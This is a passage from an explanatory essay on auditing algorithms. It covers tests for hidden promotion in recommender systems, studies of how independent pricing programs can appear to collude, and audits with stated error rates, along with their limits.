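If S(t) reaches a threshold, the test classifies the recommender as biased. Otherwise the group goes on to the next round, up to a fixed limit. The test includes more items each round because the group doesn't know how many the site is promoting.

In the following example, five users each receive three recommendations from two sites.

| User | Disliked on site 1 | Disliked on site 2 |
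|---|---|---|
| Anna | Film A | Film X |
| Ben | Films B and C | Films X and Y |
| Carla | Film D | Film Y |
| Dev | Film E | Film X |
| Ella | Film F | Film X |
| Three largest counts | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |

Each user disliked the same number of films on both sites, so no user could tell the sites apart alone. The group's average is also the same, at six disappointments out of 15 on each site, and only S(3) differs.

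The threshold depends on how many dislikes an honest recommender could produce. If a user would like 150 of the site's films, an honest recommender must give each of those at least as good a chance as any film she would dislike. A particular disliked film therefore has at most a 1 in 150 chance of coming up first. With n users who would each like f films, the expected number of dislikes falling on any t chosen films in t rounds is at most:

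p(t) = n × t × (1/f + 1/(f − 1) + … + 1/(f − t + 1))

For 100 users, eight rounds and 150 liked films, this is about 44. Krishnasamy and colleagues raise the figure to allow for chance and for the fact that the test picks out the worst films only after the reports are in. On a site with 8,729 films, the threshold comes to about 149. A site that used 40 per cent of its recommendations to promote eight films would promote them to this group about 320 times. If the users disliked most of those recommendations, the number of dislikes would be above the threshold. For the five users in the example, the same formula requires 12 dislikes out of 15, so their six are too few to accuse site 2.

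### How reliable the test is

The guarantee against false accusations covers recommenders that prefer items with higher estimated ratings and whose errors are independent between users. For example, overestimating how much Anna will like a film must not make the same mistake more likely for Ben. The chance of wrongly declaring such a recommender biased is at most 2Q/√m, where Q is the maximum number of rounds and m is the number of items. The chance of missing a biased recommender falls exponentially as the group grows or the site promotes more heavily. This second guarantee holds only if the site promotes at most Q items and users like few of them. Both guarantees assume that members report their satisfaction accurately.

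The first guarantee is almost useless for a catalogue of ordinary size. With 40 rounds and 8,729 items, it ensures only that the chance of a false accusation is below 86 per cent. Lowering that bound to 4 per cent would take about four million items.

The simulations are better evidence. Krishnasamy and colleagues used ratings from Amazon, Netflix and MovieLens, and found that 70 users were enough with the less cautious of two thresholds and 100 with the more cautious one. False positives were close to zero. A simpler test, based on the average rating of everything recommended, did much worse. Its best cut-off for a recommender that made 10 per cent of its suggestions at random also flagged an unbiased recommender that made 20 per cent at random.

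The simulations may still be too favourable. Real users had rated only a small part of each catalogue, so the researchers filled in the missing ratings with an algorithm that assumes tastes follow a few simple patterns. Such tastes are easier for a recommender to learn than real ones, so the simulated recommenders probably make fewer mistakes that affect many users at once. A recommender that overrates last year's blockbuster for everyone, for example, will concentrate dislikes on that film even if nobody paid to promote it. A positive result therefore shows that the site keeps recommending a few items to people who don't want them, but it doesn't show why.

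### Independent programs that appear to collude

Evidence of coordination between companies has a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies two sellers who repeatedly choose between a high and a low price. Each seller's program records only its own prices and profits. It has no information that a rival exists, so it can't detect or punish a rival's price cut.

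Suppose each seller earns 0.6 when both charge the high price and 0.3 when both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. What the sellers' pricing programs learn depends on how often they happen to choose the same price in the same round, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity.

| How often the prices match | Average profit from the high price | Average profit from the low price | Price the programs learn to prefer |
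|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 0.30 | High |
| 80% of rounds | 0.48 | 0.44 | High |
| 50% of rounds | 0.30 | 0.65 | Low |

If two sellers' pricing programs always choose the same price, they never collect data on what happens when one seller undercuts the other. In their records, the low price has earned 0.3 every time, so they settle on the high price. With these profits, the programs switch from the low price to the high price once their prices match about 77 per cent of the time.

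Identical programs with no randomness always end up at the high price. They start with the same records, so they make the same choice, earn the same profit and still have the same records in the next round. Programs that keep choosing some prices at random never end up there, provided their behaviour settles down, because the random choices stop their records from matching.

Pricing programs that experiment at random and then stop may end up either colluding or competing. If both try one random price and then commit to whichever looks best, they settle on the high price a quarter of the time. That probability shrinks exponentially as the experiment gets longer. When programs reduce their experimentation gradually, the outcome depends more on the profits, and the same two programs may collude in one run and compete in the next.

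Two sellers' programs can reach the high price without being identical. Douglas and colleagues simulated a common deterministic method with the two programs experimenting to different degrees, and 41.3 per cent of 73,000 runs ended at the high price. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 per cent of 71,000 runs ended there.

Two shops whose prices are high and move together may therefore simply have bought similar software, with no agreement, messages or learned response to each other. This makes matching prices weak evidence of coordination, though buyers pay just as much. The model has only two prices and no random variation in demand. In a more detailed simulation with 100 prices, such variation generally lowered the prices that the deterministic programs charged, so accidental matching may be rarer in real markets.

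### Testing how pricing programs respond

Since prices alone can mislead, researchers have tested how programs react to each other's price changes. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and took the other's response as evidence of punishment. But in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the other program also cut its price when the first was forced to raise its own, so the response may not be punishment for undercutting.

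Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. After a forced cut, 98.2 per cent of pairs returned to their old prices, as Calvano and colleagues had found. After a forced rise, the other program cut its price in 960 of the pairs. The researchers then tested programs that had learned nothing, with random numbers in their tables. These returned to their old prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, compared with 99.2 per cent for trained pairs. A test that looked only for a return to the old price would therefore give a false alarm in about seven out of ten trials with untrained programs.

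Prices commonly return to their earlier pattern after a disturbance because each program looks only at the last pair of prices. There are only 225 such pairs, so two fixed programs must eventually repeat themselves. In 914 of the trained pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same repeating pattern, so prices would have gone back to it after any disturbance.

The forced price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But when the researchers calculated the best possible plan against each partner, that plan raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. They think prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never found it. The gain fell to 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, so the training method explains part of the gain. Calvano and colleagues' finding that programs without memory earned much less still stands, but it doesn't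 show that the programs used their memory to deter price cuts.

An auditor should also test pricing programs with the partners they trained with, because someone who tested one seller's program against a new opponent might conclude that it was harmless. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the average fell to 0.134.

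Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose recording the price each program would charge in every situation. The auditor draws an arrow from each situation to the next, then looks for a bottleneck that most routes pass through on the way back to the usual prices, which could be a shared punishment price. Across 1,800 simulated pairs, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with how collusive profits were. That leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the researchers have not yet set a cut-off, so the method has no error rate. They write that a suspicious graph "is not a finding of collusion". Work by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gives another reason for caution, because a route back to high prices need not be a punishment.

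### An audit with stated error rates

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives error rates for its audit, which uses a seller's records of prices and sales to estimate the seller's calibrated regret. Calibrated regret is the extra profit the seller could have made by replacing each price with the best alternative every time it charged that price.

Suppose a seller set a price of 10 in 100 rounds and made 30 sales. Its program sometimes charges 8 at random, and the auditor uses those random rounds to estimate that a price of 8 would have brought 60 sales in the same 100 rounds.

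| Cost per item | Profit at 10 | Profit at 8 | Regret over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 240 | 60 |
| 7 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

If each item costs the seller 4, the seller passed up an obvious profit by not cutting its price, which a competitive seller would not do for long. If each item costs 7, the same records look competitive. In one simulation by Hartline and colleagues, programs that charged too much would have failed an audit that used their true cost, but passed if the auditor had considered a much higher cost plausible.

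The auditor sets a limit on regret and accepts a 5 per cent error rate. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below the limit passes at least 95 per cent of the time, and a seller whose regret is more than twice the limit at every plausible cost fails at least 95 per cent of the time. The audit guarantees no result for sellers in between. Where the records don't show how much would have sold at a given price, the auditor assumes the figure least favourable to the seller.

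That guarantee can require a lot of data. For a seller who has ten possible prices and chooses each with a probability of at least a tenth, and a limit of 5 per cent of the highest price, the formula gives about 80 million rounds. At one price per second, these would take about two and a half years. Less data may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

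Even a 5 per cent error rate produces many false alarms when offenders are rare. If 20 of 1,000 sellers have high regret and the other 980 are below the limit, the audit will catch about 19 of the 20 but may also wrongly flag up to 49 of the rest.

These error rates concern regret, not collusion. A seller may fail the audit because its pricing program is badly designed, even if no rival is involved. The matching programs that Douglas and colleagues studied should fail too, since each could have earned 1 instead of 0.6 by undercutting the other. The audit is therefore useful to a regulator who wants to stop high prices whatever their cause, but not to a court that has to establish that the sellers had an agreement.

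All these tests come from simulations, mostly of Q-learning programs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning, so nobody knows how often the tests would be wrong about deployed software.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The studies in the earlier sections used several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

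| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's feed | Anna dislikes a recommended film | The recommendation suited her badly | Whether the cause was a mistake, chance or promotion |
| Pooled reports | 100 users compare their dislikes | The site pushes a few unwanted items on many people | Whether anyone paid for them |
| Controlled pairs of inputs | The same political email with two different links | The link changed what the filter did | Why the link mattered, and how much other mail it affected |
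| A randomised trial | Mozilla's volunteers with different versions of a button | The average effect of a control | Its effect on one person, and how the system produces it |
| The system's records | Payments, messages, prices and costs | Whether a company sold placements or its programs exchanged messages | What other companies' systems did |

More of one kind of evidence does not always make up for the lack of another. Pooled reports from a million users could prove that a site promotes eight films, but not whether it sold the placements or its program overrates those films. One payment record could settle that, but it would not show how many people were recommended films they disliked, as the pooled reports do.

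Randomised trials of coordination have to assign whole markets rather than individual sellers. If a regulator changed the software of one randomly chosen seller in each market, that seller's rivals would respond, so they could not serve as an untouched comparison. The regulator could instead require the sellers in a randomly chosen half of the markets to stop using shared pricing software. Lower prices in those markets would show that the shared software had raised prices, but not whether it did so by passing on confidential information or by synchronising the sellers' price experiments.

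### Why explaining one decision cannot reveal a pattern

Suppose one of the two matching sellers has to explain its price, and its program reports, "High, because high prices have earned 0.60 per round and low prices 0.30." This explanation is faithful and complete, because the program used nothing else. But low prices earned so little because the rival always cut its price in the same round. The program has no record of the rival, so improving the explanation could not reveal this. Someone would have to compare the two sellers' price histories to find it.

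Hidden advertising has the same problem. Suppose a site uses Anna's taste to choose which of its promoted films to show her, and it shows her a thriller labelled "Recommended because you like thrillers". The label may be true, but she can't learn from it that the site also recommended the film to people who hate thrillers.

Collecting explanations from several systems can help if they show a common cause, such as a blocklist entry that four email providers all cite for refusing a sender's mail. The two sellers' explanations would also match, but each would refer only to that seller's own profits, and would be just as true of two shops that had never competed.
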